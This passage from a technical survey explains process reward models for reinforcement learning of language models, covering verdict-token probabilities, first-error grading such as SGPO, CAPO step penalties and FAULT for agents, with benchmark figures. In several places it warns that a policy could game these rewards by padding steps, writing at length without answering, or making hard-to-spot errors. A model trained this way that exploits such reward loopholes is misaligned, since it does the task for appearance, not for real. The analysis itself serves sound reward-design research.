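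This gives one number for everything the judge has read, despite the many step verdicts. When the researchers used ThinkPRM to guide a search, they had it score partial solutions. A builder could get step rewards the same way by scoring every prefix, but solution B would then need five long critiques.

QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, wrote the training critiques for solutions in PRM800K, a dataset with a human label for each step. The researchers kept 1,000 critiques in which every verdict matched the human label, using about 8,000 step labels in total. In a larger comparison, they checked only whether the final verdict matched the correctness of the answer. This left almost twice as many critiques but produced a substantially worse judge.

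The table compares models before and after this training on the OlympiadBench part of *ProcessBench*. The F1 depends only on whether the overall "yes" or "no" is right, so it is not comparable with scores for locating the first error. Random guessing would get an F1 of 39.1.

| Judge | F1 before | F1 after | Unusable outputs before | Unusable outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
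| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

For the smallest model, much of the improvement must come from learning to give a usable answer at all. A fairer comparison is with a discriminative PRM that Khalifa and colleagues trained from the same 14B model on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points of F1 on *ProcessBench*. In best-of-N selection, ThinkPRM also beat it by 8 per cent on physics questions and 4.5 per cent on programming problems, despite being trained only on mathematics.

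These experiments, like GenRM's, concern selection and search rather than policy training. They are good evidence that critiques help, but they don't show how much the verdict's probability adds, because neither paper's main experiments compare it with the plain verdict from the same critique.

### Faults at the verdict position

The formula assumes that each verdict has only one wording, but a judge may also write "correct" without the capital, "right", or "not correct". If "Correct" has a probability of 0.09 at the verdict on step 4, "Incorrect" 0.11 and "Not" 0.75, the formula gives 0.45, although the judge would reject the step almost nine times in ten. Adding up the variants of each verdict first gives 0.09/0.95, or about 0.09. Tokenizers cause a related error, because some split "Incorrect" into two tokens, and the second may be "correct". Short answers such as "yes" and "no" avoid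 most of these errors, but it is still worth printing the ten most likely tokens for a few hundred critiques before training.

The score means little if other tokens hold nearly all of the probability. With 0.002 on "correct" and 0.001 on "incorrect", the score is 0.002 / 0.003, or about 0.67, even though the judge had a 99.7% chance of producing a different token. A builder should log the sum of the two probabilities and treat a low sum as a missing verdict.

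The normalization can also go wrong. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, point out that raw score probabilities don't add up to one when other tokens have some of the probability, and they correct for this with a softmax. Their published formula applies the softmax to the probabilities instead of the log-probabilities. This would give step 4 a score of 0.33 instead of 0.1, and the score for a choice between two verdict words would always fall between 0.27 and 0.73.

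The order of the options can also shift the result. Researchers have studied this mainly in judges that compare two answers and favor the one in a particular position. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, presented each pair in both orders. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and ties allowed, merging the two sets of probabilities before choosing a winner gave 73.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.7 per cent for choosing a winner in each order and then merging the choices. The equivalent for a single step is to ask "correct or incorrect?" and "incorrect or correct?" after the same critique and average the two scores. This takes only a few extra tokens, but how much it helps with step verdicts is unknown.

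The wording of the request can greatly affect the accuracy of the verdict. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained QwQ model for a single yes or no on OlympiadBench solutions, its F1 was 50.6. Asking it to find the first wrong step before answering raised the F1 to 65.4, and asking for a verdict on every step lowered it to 40.1.

Some critiques never reach a verdict. The unusable outputs in the table came from judges that didn't follow the format, solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Wang, Zhang and Choi look for the verdict where the prescribed format puts it. If it isn't there, they use the last position where verdict tokens hold more than half of the probability. If no position qualifies, they assign the lowest score, or a tie when the judge compares two answers.

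Giving a solution the lowest score by default when its critique ends without a verdict is risky because it penalizes the policy for the judge's failure. If long solutions lead to critiques that run out of tokens, the policy will learn to write short solutions. Sampling another critique or leaving the solution out of the update is safer. Appending the verdict question, as in ThinkPRM, always produces a number, but the critique may have broken off in the middle of a check, so the log should record whether it had finished.

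Some commercial interfaces return only text, and others list probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. If "correct" is missing from such a list, its probability is at most that of the least likely token listed. If an interface returns no probabilities, a builder can paste the finished critique into a new prompt and sample the verdict repeatedly. Twenty samples would estimate a probability of 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.07, and would be too few to distinguish 0.01 from 0.001.

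### Why the probability is usually near 0 or 1

The 0.1 for step 4 is unusually moderate. Just before the verdict, the judge has written that the fraction reduces to 1/4, not 1/5, and such text rarely continues with "Correct". A more typical score would be 0.01 or less. Khalifa and colleagues list the clustering of scores near 0 and 1 as a limitation of generative PRMs. They attribute it partly to language models' general overconfidence and partly to the use of words like "yes" and "no", whose probabilities tend to be extreme.

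Even a judge without these faults would give extreme scores after a one-sided critique, because the probability is conditional on that critique. The judge's overall probability that the step is correct is an average over all the critiques it might have written:

$$p(\text{correct}\mid x,y) = \sum_v p(v\mid x,y)\; p(\text{correct}\mid x,y,v)$$

A single reading gives only the last factor, for one $v$. Suppose that three in ten critiques of step 4 accept the division and end with a probability of 0.98, and the other seven reject it and end with 0.02. The overall probability is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.31. But each reading is either 0.98 or 0.02, depending on which critique the judge wrote. The reading therefore measures how strongly the critique determines the verdict, while most of the judge's uncertainty about the step comes from which critique it writes. Averaging over several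 critiques captures that uncertainty but takes more computation, which a later section works out.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this sharpening. They had judges rate answers from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first, and calculated the standard deviation of the probability distribution over the nine scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the explanation reduced the standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B.

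The probability can still be informative when the critique is undecided. One of the faulty verifications that Khalifa and colleagues reproduce contains doubts about several steps of a geometry solution, then ends with "I'll say yes, but with some reservations". Using only the verdict gives this a score of 1. The probability of "yes" may be lower, but it may not be, because the sentence before it already gives the answer.

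A critique with several verdicts has another problem, which the same researchers call step label interference. Once the judge marks one step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as incorrect. In solution B, the probability for step 5 would depend on the verdict on step 4 as well as on the conversion to 20 per cent.

Reading the probability before the critique would avoid the sharpening, but would lose the checking that made GenRM's reasoning version better than its direct version. Developers can instead recalibrate the scores or train a separate output to replace the verdict token, which a later section covers.

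### The mean and the mode of a judgment

If "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, the probability of "correct" is the mean of the judge's distribution over verdicts. A judge that always picks its most likely word gives the mode. Several studies compare means and modes for models that rate chat answers, summaries or translations. These studies are indirect evidence for step rewards, because their scales usually have more than two values and their targets are mostly human ratings or preferences.

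In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, the mean was more accurate than the mode at picking the preferred answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. The advantage was larger when the judge gave no explanation first, as these accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench show.

| Score taken from the 1–9 ratings | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Mean | 72.7% | 79.3% |

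When the judges rated answers and the researchers used the mean, leaving out the explanation helped in 30 of 40 cases. This does not necessarily contradict GenRM's results, because the explanations were short, came from judges not trained to write them, and often concerned matters of taste. Working through the steps helps more when checking a calculation. We can more safely generalize the finding that the mean and the mode are nearly the same after an explanation, so the probability adds less.

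Wang, Song and colleagues prove that the mode can discard differences that the mean preserves. On a five-point scale, one answer might get a probability of 0.9 for a score of 4 and 0.1 for a 5, while another answer gets 0.5 for a 4, 0.3 for a 3 and 0.2 for a 2. Both have a mode of 4, but their means are 4.1 and 3.3. A binary verdict is even coarser, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "correct".

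*TrustJudge* also reports how often a judge's ratings of two answers contradicted its direct comparison of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share was 23.3 per cent with plain scores, 15.8 per cent with a simple probability-weighted score and 14.9 per cent with the paper's own method. Part of this drop comes from breaking ties. Two equal ratings count as a contradiction whenever the comparison has a winner, so even breaking ties at random would remove about half of those contradictions.

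The same paper reports the only experiment among these studies that trains a policy. The researchers used a judge's scores to choose preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimization, which trains on fixed pairs instead of rewards. Replacing plain five-point scores with *TrustJudge*'s scores on a 100-point scale raised the trained Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on a chat benchmark from 20.9 to 24.2 per cent. The experiment changed both the scale and the use of probabilities, so it doesn't show which helped.

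In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) combine the ratings of six small judges. They compared hard scores (modes) with soft scores (means) on five rating scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and soft scores agreed better with human ratings in most runs. The combining model's average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.263 with only hard scores, 0.310 with only soft scores and 0.367 with both. The prompts asked only for a score, so the judges wrote no critique beforehand that could sharpen the probabilities. The researchers caution that their calibration results apply to the combined scores, not to the token probabilities.

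Their analysis does support having the judge choose between two verdict words. With three or more labels, the mean of the judge's distribution loses information. For example, on a scale of 1 to 3, an even split between 1 and 3 has the same mean as complete certainty in 2. With two labels, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the verdict probability keeps all the information in the judge's output at that position.

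### When the probability helps GRPO

Under GRPO, plain verdicts and probabilities differ most as rewards when every solution in a group gets the same verdict. Suppose the judge calls all four solutions in a group incorrect. Plain verdicts give each solution a reward of 0, so there is no update. If the rewards are instead the probabilities of a "correct" verdict, and these are 0.02, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01, the advantages are −0.65, +1.70, −0.26 and −0.78.

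This helps if the second solution really is more likely to be right. In the study by Wang, Zhang and Choi, when models judged RewardBench pairs without writing explanations, comparing the modes of their score distributions produced ties for 17 per cent of pairs with GPT-4o and 35 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, comparing the means gave the right answer 72 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 69 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would get 50. The probabilities therefore contained a real but weak preference that was lost when only the modes were compared.

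The probability of the verdict token does not help if a checker has already shown that all four answers are wrong. Each solution then has a true value of 0, and the solution to which the judge assigns the highest probability of being correct is the one whose error is least apparent to it. Using that probability to break the tie would train the policy to make mistakes that are hard to spot. This is less of a problem for step verdicts because wrong solutions contain sound steps. In solution B, a high probability for steps 1 to 3 and a low one for step 4 reflect a real difference in correctness, though a plausible wrong step can still get an undeserved reward.

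Near-certain verdicts cause a different problem. Four good solutions might get scores of 0.9990, 0.9994, 0.9991 and 0.9993. Differences this small can come from the phrasing of a critique or from rounding in the hardware, but GRPO would still turn them into full-sized advantages, as it did with the scores of 0.52 and 0.48. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, but this weakens the effect only if the constant is at least comparable to the spread of the scores.

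Before training, a builder can test whether the probability of the verdict token reliably ranks solutions that got the same verdict. The judge scores the same solutions twice, writing fresh critiques each time, and the builder looks only at pairs of solutions whose verdicts matched both times. If the two sets of probabilities rank these pairs the same way only about half the time, the ranking is noise. Agreement well above half shows that the ranking is repeatable, but a judge can also repeat a bias, such as a preference for longer steps, so the builder still needs to check the ranking against a sample with human labels.

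If the small differences are noise, the reward should not depend on them. Wang, Song and colleagues treat two scores as tied when they differ by less than a set tolerance, and recommend a small positive value for it. The equivalent for GRPO is to round the probabilities, or to skip a group when its scores vary no more than repeated readings of a single solution. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns all four of the near-certain scores above into 1, so that group gives no update, while the group with the 0.20 still does.

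## Locating the first error and grading by its position

A critique of solution B can end with the number of the first wrong step, here step 4, instead of a verdict on each step. That number is enough to compare failed attempts, since an attempt that first goes wrong in step 4 of 5 got further than one that first goes wrong in step 2.

### Why the first error

Two careful readers who disagree about step 5 of B can still agree that the first error is in step 4. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training should use PRMs only to find the first error. Benchmarks such as *ProcessBench* test this skill, whereas nobody can say what numerical score a step should get.

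The steps before the error are often worth keeping. In 3,000 wrong solutions sampled during training, the same researchers found at least one correct step before the first error in 88 per cent, and these steps made up 34 per cent of a solution on average. They also had a policy attempt each of the 30 AIME25 competition problems 32 times. On eight problems, every attempt failed, but the policy solved the problem at least once when it continued from the correct opening steps of a failed attempt. This comparison overstates the benefit of the openings, because the policy made 32 attempts from each one, or up to 1,024 more attempts per problem.

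The position of the first error is most useful in an all-wrong group, where every sample fails and the outcome reward gives no update. Such groups are common on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, all eight samples in a group will fail 66 per cent of the time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) found that a small Qwen3 model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 MATH training problems. All-wrong groups are more common with untrained agents. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the first training iteration, 9 of 16 groups were all wrong on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

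### From a position to a reward

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, propose a method, SGPO, that grades failures by position. The judge finds the first error, and the number of steps before it divided by the total number of steps gives the reasoning trajectory score, or RTS. B's first error is in step 4 of 5, so its RTS is 0.6. C's is in step 2 of 5, so its RTS is 0.2. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, then turns the RTS into a reward:

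$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is right}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\mathrm{RTS}(y)-\gamma)}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the steepness of the curve and $\gamma$ its midpoint, the RTS at which the reward is 0.5. With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, B scores 0.73 and C scores 0.05. The paper lists the two values in the opposite order, almost certainly by mistake, since $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 10$ would give every wrong solution about 0.01. *Save the Good Prefix* reprints the formula with a different sign in the exponent, which would give a higher reward for an earlier error, so any implementation is worth testing on a pair like B and C.

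The formula grades every wrong solution, but in the main experiments Chen and colleagues called the judge only for all-wrong groups, and only in the first 3 of 12 passes through the training problems. Without the restriction to all-wrong groups, a wrong solution could earn almost as much as a right one in the same group. A solution whose only error is in the last of ten steps has an RTS of 0.9 and a reward of 0.98, while a right solution has a reward of 1. The marble group contains two right answers, so SGPO as tested would leave its rewards at 1, 0, 0 and 1. It would also miss the invalid cancellation in D, because the judge never reads solutions with right answers.

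Suppose the policy had instead sampled B, C and two solutions that go wrong in their first step. Their rewards are 0.73, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.73, −0.49, −0.62 and −0.62. With the plain RTS as the reward, C would have an advantage of zero. The sigmoid gives nearly equal, low rewards to solutions with early errors, and its rewards differ most among solutions that fail around the middle.

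Two measures make the error position that the judge reports more reliable. The first is to give the judge a reference solution and have it check the attempt sentence by sentence, tracing how the mistake leads to the wrong answer. This is easier than solving the problem, but the judge may mistake a departure from the reference for an error. For example, if solution A is the reference, the judge might object to B's first step, which counts the marbles that are not red. The second measure is to have the judge assess each solution several times and use the most frequent position. If four critiques put the first error in B at steps 4, 4, 2 and 4, the position used is step 4.

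### A model with two steps

Chen and colleagues analyze a two-step problem to explain why partial credit should speed up learning. The policy does the first step well with probability $p$ and, after a good first step, does the second well with probability $q$. A bad first step always leads to failure. The group has two samples. The outcome reward is 1 if both steps are good and 0 otherwise, while SGPO also gives ½ for a good first step followed by a bad second one.

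An update widens the gap between the logits of the good and the bad option. With a step size of 1, the expected change in this gap is:

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the outcome reward | $p(1-p)\,q$ | $p\,q(1-q)$ |
| SGPO | $p(1-p)$ | $p^2q(1-q)$ |

Partial credit removes the factor $q$ from the first step, so the policy can learn to take a good first step before it can finish the solution. But it slows learning of the second step by a factor of $p$. When two samples both fail but only one has a good first step, that one gets a positive advantage, which also raises the probability of its bad second step.

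Starting from $p = q = 0.5$, one update raises the chance of solving the problem from 0.25 to 0.290 with SGPO and to 0.282 with GRPO. Chen and colleagues prove that SGPO stays ahead at every later update from this starting point, assuming a judge that makes no mistakes. But from $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, the same formulas give 0.500 after one update with SGPO and 0.503 with GRPO. Partial credit slightly slows improvement once the policy nearly always starts well, which is a reason to use it only early in training.

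*CoRPO* (2025) objects to graded rewards for failed solutions in general, because a failed solution that scores above the group average gets a positive advantage. In the marble group where every solution is wrong, B's advantage of +1.73 reinforces its false division as well as its correct opening. Liu, Yu and colleagues partly avoid this by giving the extra reward only to tokens before the first error.

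### Results with SGPO

The online experiments trained five models on AIME problems from 1997 to 2023, with eight samples per problem. The table shows average accuracy over nine mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Judge | Before training | GRPO | SGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Claude 3.7 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
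| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | o4-mini | 39.9 | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | o4-mini | 43.7 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

The 45.6 is the average of that run's nine scores; the paper prints 45.06, apparently with two digits swapped. SGPO beat GRPO on average for all five models, usually by about a point, though not on every benchmark. These are best-tuned runs, so they probably overstate the gain a little. When Chen and colleagues repeated the 7B training four times with QwQ-32B as the judge, the average was 64.6, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Voting over four judgments raised the average to 65.2 and lowered the standard deviation to 0.2. Both averages are higher than GRPO's 63.7, but by less than the 2.5 points in the table.

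The evidence for the sigmoid is weaker. Chen and colleagues found that removing its two parameters made training less stable and less accurate over repeated runs. In the main results, however, the QwQ-judged policy averages 64.9 across its nine scores with the parameters and 64.8 without them.

In an offline experiment, the policy trained only on groups in which all six samples had failed, with each sample graded by the position of its first error. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved from 64.2 to 69.5 per cent on AMC23 and from 17.1 to 20.4 per cent on AIME24, hardly changed on OlympiadBench, and fell from 83.6 to 83.0 per cent on MATH500. Failed samples therefore provide a usable training signal, although AMC23 and AIME24 have only 40 and 30 problems.

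If the gain comes from groups in which every answer is wrong, SGPO should mainly help with problems that GRPO cannot solve at all. On 209 problems from five benchmarks, the policy trained with SGPO solved 180 at least once in 16 attempts, and the policy trained with GRPO solved 171. The SGPO policy solved ten problems that the GRPO policy did not, and missed one that the GRPO policy solved. Calls to the judge added about 10 per cent to the time of each pass that used them, or 2.5 per cent to the whole run.

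SGPO helped less when failures were short, noisy or wrong from the start. It works best on local mistakes and on solutions that run out of tokens before finishing. However, if the judge finds no error in an unfinished solution, that solution gets an RTS of 1 and a reward of 0.99, the highest possible in an all-wrong group. A policy could learn to write at length without giving an answer, so a builder should log the share of unfinished solutions.

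### When the judge is unsure of the position

A majority vote discards the judge's uncertainty about where the first error is. Agnihotri and Kapoor keep it by having the judge produce a probability distribution over positions. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives a solution and the question of which step contains the first error. An added output layer gives a probability for each step and for "none", without a written critique, and the researchers average the results over two orders of the options. A judge that writes critiques can supply a similar distribution if the builder samples several and counts how often they place the first error at each position.

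If $q(k)$ is the probability that the first error is in step $k$ of $n$, the expected fraction of steps before the first error is

$$\text{prog} = q(\text{none}) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} q(k)\,\frac{k-1}{n}.$$

Suppose the judge assigns equal probability to step 2 and step 4 as the location of the first error in solution B. An error in step 2 would leave a fifth of the solution sound, and one in step 4 would leave three fifths. The expected fraction is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If the probabilities change to 0.45 and 0.55, the expected fraction rises to 0.42. If SGPO used only the more likely position, a shift of the same size that changed which step was more likely could move B's reward from 0.05 to 0.73.

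The expected fraction equals the average, over all $n$ prefixes, of the probability that the prefix contains no error. For the evenly split judge, these probabilities are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which again average 0.4. A PRM that scores prefixes for errors can therefore supply the same reward without being prompted for the error's position. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses prefix probabilities to locate the error, placing it at the first prefix whose probability of being error-free is below 0.5.

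For training, Agnihotri and Kapoor give a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer a reward of half its expected fraction. If the judge were certain of the correct positions, B would get 0.3 and C would get 0.1. A wrong answer can't get more than 0.5, so this reward can safely be used for all groups, not just those where every answer is wrong.

The formula counts the probability of "none" as full progress, even when the checker has already marked the answer wrong. A failed solution therefore earns a higher reward if the judge overlooks its error than if the judge finds it. In a test on failed solutions to hard problems, the judge chose "none" 9.6 per cent of the time. One remedy is to drop "none" for wrong answers and rescale the other probabilities to add up to one, except when the solution ran out of tokens.

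### Testing the location by re-solving

The judge's answers to the position question had an average F1 of 0.76 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 0.70 when Agnihotri and Kapoor put the same question to the underlying Qwen model and read its option tokens. The solutions in *ProcessBench* came from other models, so the researchers also tested the judge on the policy's own failures, without human labels. They took 800 failed solutions to hard problems and had the untrained policy finish each one four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. If the flagged step causes the failure, including it should lower the success rate.

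| Flagged step chosen by | Success from before the step | Success from after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.091 | 0.097 |
| Underlying Qwen model | 0.106 | 0.061 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge | 0.133 | 0.069 |

Including the step that the judge flagged roughly halved the success rate, while including a random step made no clear difference. The judge's advantage over the underlying model was small. On the 668 solutions where both flagged a step, including the judge's step lowered the success rate by 0.016 more than including the underlying model's step, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.031.

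The test shows that the flagged steps tend to be harmful, which is what matters for a reward, but it doesn't show that they are the first errors. A judge that missed a small slip in step 2 and flagged a serious mistake in step 6 could produce the same kind of drop in success rate. The policy solved only 13 per cent of its attempts even when it continued from before the flagged step, so sound early steps were usually not enough to solve these problems.

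### Training on hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter policy on the 1,758 MATH problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. They did three runs of 50 steps that differed only in the reward. The first used the answer key alone, the second added step credit for failures, and the third used the judge alone, replacing the answer key with the judge's probability that the final answer was right.

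| Reward | MATH500 | Hardest MATH500 level | Minutes per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2 | 44.8 | – |
| Answer key | 75.3 | 50.6 | about 4 |
| Answer key and step credit | 75.7 | 52.1 | about 8 |
| Judge only | 74.1 | 48.9 | about 13.5 |

None of the differences between the three trained policies is statistically significant. On MATH500, adding step credit to the answer-key reward raised the score by 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to +2.1. The policy trained with the judge alone scored 1.2 points lower than the one trained with the answer key alone, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.5 for the difference. The researchers did only one training run per reward, and evaluating the same checkpoint twice could change its score by about a point. The judge-only policy scored significantly higher than the untrained one, and the researchers attribute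 its shortfall against the answer-key policy to overconfident probabilities on hard problems.

Step credit hardly changed accuracy, even though 42 to 51 per cent of the groups in that run were all wrong and so gave an update that the answer key alone could not. It also made training steps take twice as long. The updates may have been too small. The expected fractions of failed solutions had a standard deviation of 0.19, which halving reduces to about 0.1, and this experiment used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't enlarge small differences. SGPO divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, so its all-wrong groups produced full-sized advantages. SGPO also trained for longer and showed its judge a reference solution, and no experiment separates these explanations.

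### The decisive error in agent tasks

An agent's first error may matter little. For example, an agent might waste one move looking for a cup in an empty drawer, but fail only because it later puts down the wrong object. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors anywhere in the episode and uses task outcomes to estimate how much each kind of error matters.

In FAULT, the policy also acts as the judge. After each episode, it is told whether it succeeded and lists its errors, giving the type, the step and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards any error whose quotation doesn't match the step's text. A regression then compares successes and failures at the same task to find which types of error occur more often in failures. The types most strongly linked to failure get the highest weights, on a scale from 0 to 1.

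For example, a ten-step episode might contain a pointless return to an already searched drawer at step 3, with a weight of 0.4, and a wrong object at step 6, with a weight of 1. Each type of error occurs once in ten steps, so the episode's score is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.14. If the penalty strength is 0.5, the total penalty is 0.07. FAULT divides this penalty in proportion to the weights, so step 3 loses 0.02, step 6 loses 0.05, and the other eight steps lose nothing. A cap keeps the total penalty below the difference between the rewards for success and failure.

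Because penalties can differ even when outcomes are the same, far more groups contribute to training. On ALFWorld, 95 per cent of groups had a usable difference in credit under FAULT, compared with 41 per cent under GRPO and 72 per cent under GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken from the same state. These differences could still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues also tested where the penalties fell. A separate language model read 300 failed episodes and marked the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned failure into success. The researchers ranked the steps of each episode by penalty and averaged one divided by the rank of the decisive step, allowing an error of one step. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and random ranking 0.266. FAULT gave its largest penalty to the exact decisive step in 82 of the 300 episodes.

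FAULT places credit better than the alternatives but still misses the exact step about three times in four, at least as judged by another language model. The quotation check can't prevent this because it confirms only that the agent took an action, not that the action was a mistake.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, FAULT solved 91.0 per cent of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.6 for GiGPO and 71.6 for GRPO from the same starting checkpoint. On question answering with a search tool, where episodes last at most four steps, it scored 43.8, behind GiGPO's 46.5 and GRPO's 45.7. Locating the error seems to help mainly in long episodes, where it is hard to judge any one step from the final outcome. An earlier version that spread the penalty over all steps reached only 77.6 per cent on ALFWorld, but it differed from FAULT in other ways too.

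### Where the position misleads

The position of the first error is only a rough measure of progress. If B had begun with a step that restated the problem, its first error would have been in step 5 of 6, and its SGPO reward would have risen from 0.73 to 0.84. If it had instead stopped right after the false division, the error would have been in step 4 of 4, and the reward would have been 0.92. Neither change brings the policy closer to the answer, but the policy can raise its reward by padding the part before the error. The score also depends on how the builder divides the text. Merging B's first two steps lowers the reward to 0.50.

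Grading by the position of the first error also gives no credit for anything after it, even work that doesn't depend on it. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a graph of requirements. In one shopping example, size and scent depend on choosing the right type of product, but price doesn't. If the agent has met all four requirements and then switches to the wrong product type, it loses all credit for the type, keeps 37 per cent of the credit for size and scent, and keeps full credit for price. The total falls from 1 to 0.43. Performance dropped when a single chain, in which everything after an error depends on it, replaced the graph. Mathematical solutions are more like chains than shopping tasks are, so grading them by the first error loses less information.

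Misplacing the first error by one step can change the reward a lot. Placing B's first error in step 3 lowers its SGPO reward from 0.73 to 0.27, and placing it in step 5 raises it to 0.95. The half-weighted fraction is less sensitive, moving from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.4. The effect is smaller in longer solutions because each step is a smaller share of the total. With 30 steps, even the steepest part of the sigmoid changes by only about 0.08 per step. If the reward applies to individual steps, however, a longer solution doesn't reduce the effect. A judgment one step too early penalizes the correct fraction 16/64, and one step too late rewards the false division.

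Grading by the first error also ignores later recovery. This is harmless if the solution still reaches the right answer, because it then gets a reward of 1 anyway. But suppose a solution has an error in step 1, corrects it in step 2, and fails for another reason in step 9. Its RTS is zero, the same as for a solution that never made sense. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on training robots, instead uses the last visible error from which the robot didn't recover. It keeps the penalty up to that point and removes it from the actions that follow. For written solutions, the equivalent would be to ask the judge for the first error that the solution never corrects.

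Finally, a group in which every solution is wrong can still give no update. If all four solutions go wrong in step 4 of 5, their rewards are equal and every advantage is again zero. Chen, Li and colleagues rarely saw this in their experiments, where solutions were long and groups had eight samples, but ties are more likely in short solutions because the first error has fewer possible positions. The expected fraction seldom produces exact ties, but small differences between wrong solutions may reflect only the judge's noise, which GRPO would again enlarge when it divides by the standard deviation.

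## Giving every step its own verdict

In solution C, a reward based on the first error reflects the wrong sum in step 2 but not the separate mistake in step 4. A judge that marks every step can catch both. It can also catch the invalid cancellation in D, even though D's answer is right.

### CAPO

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, use an ordinary language model as the judge and don't train it for the task. A program divides the solution at its line breaks and puts a numbered tag around each piece. The judge receives the problem, a reference solution and the tagged solution, and returns the numbers of the wrong steps. It covers all the steps in one pass, whereas many PRMs need a separate call for each. The list then combines with the outcome reward $r$ to give every token a reward:

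$$R_t = W_{\text{whole}}\, r - W_{\text{process}}\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{token } t \text{ is in a wrong step}]$$

The last factor is 1 if the token belongs to a step on the list and 0 if not. With the weights that the researchers recommend, $W_{\text{whole}} = 2$ and $W_{\text{process}} = 1$, a judge that makes no mistakes would give the marble solutions these rewards:

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
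| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | | 0 | 0 | |

The false division in B now scores lower than the correct sum before it, and the cancellation in D scores lower than the steps around it. Whether a reward of 1 makes the cancellation more or less likely depends on the baseline, which a later section covers.

The prompt tells the judge to check each step independently and not to call a step wrong merely because it uses an earlier wrong result, as in the marble table. Without this instruction, a judge might also list step 5 of B and steps 3 and 5 of C as wrong. Xie and colleagues report that the instruction helped in preliminary experiments but give no figures.

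The judge doesn't always follow the instruction. In the paper's example of a failed solution to a quadratic problem, the judge listed six steps, none of which contains a new mistake. Five only carry earlier errors forward, and the sixth is only the words "Solving for v, we find". The judge left out the step that introduced a sign error and a later step that added tenths to hundredths without converting them. One example can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to check some of the lists by hand before training.

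The prompt also makes solutions like D harder to catch. The judge first decides whether the solution is correct, and lists the wrong steps only if it isn't. A judge that sees 25 in both D and the reference may call D correct and list nothing, so the cancellation gets the full reward of 2. A builder who wants to penalize such steps would do better to request the list for every solution.

### Choosing the weights

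Because the outcome has the larger weight, every token in a solution with a right answer scores higher than any token in a solution with a wrong one. To test this choice, Xie and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with four penalties, keeping $W_{\text{whole}}$ at 2. The last column averages the six benchmark scores listed for each run. The paper's own averages are two to three points lower but rank the penalties in the same order.

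| Penalty | Wrong step, right answer | Sound step, wrong answer | Wrong step, wrong answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 31.2 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | −5 | 29.6 |

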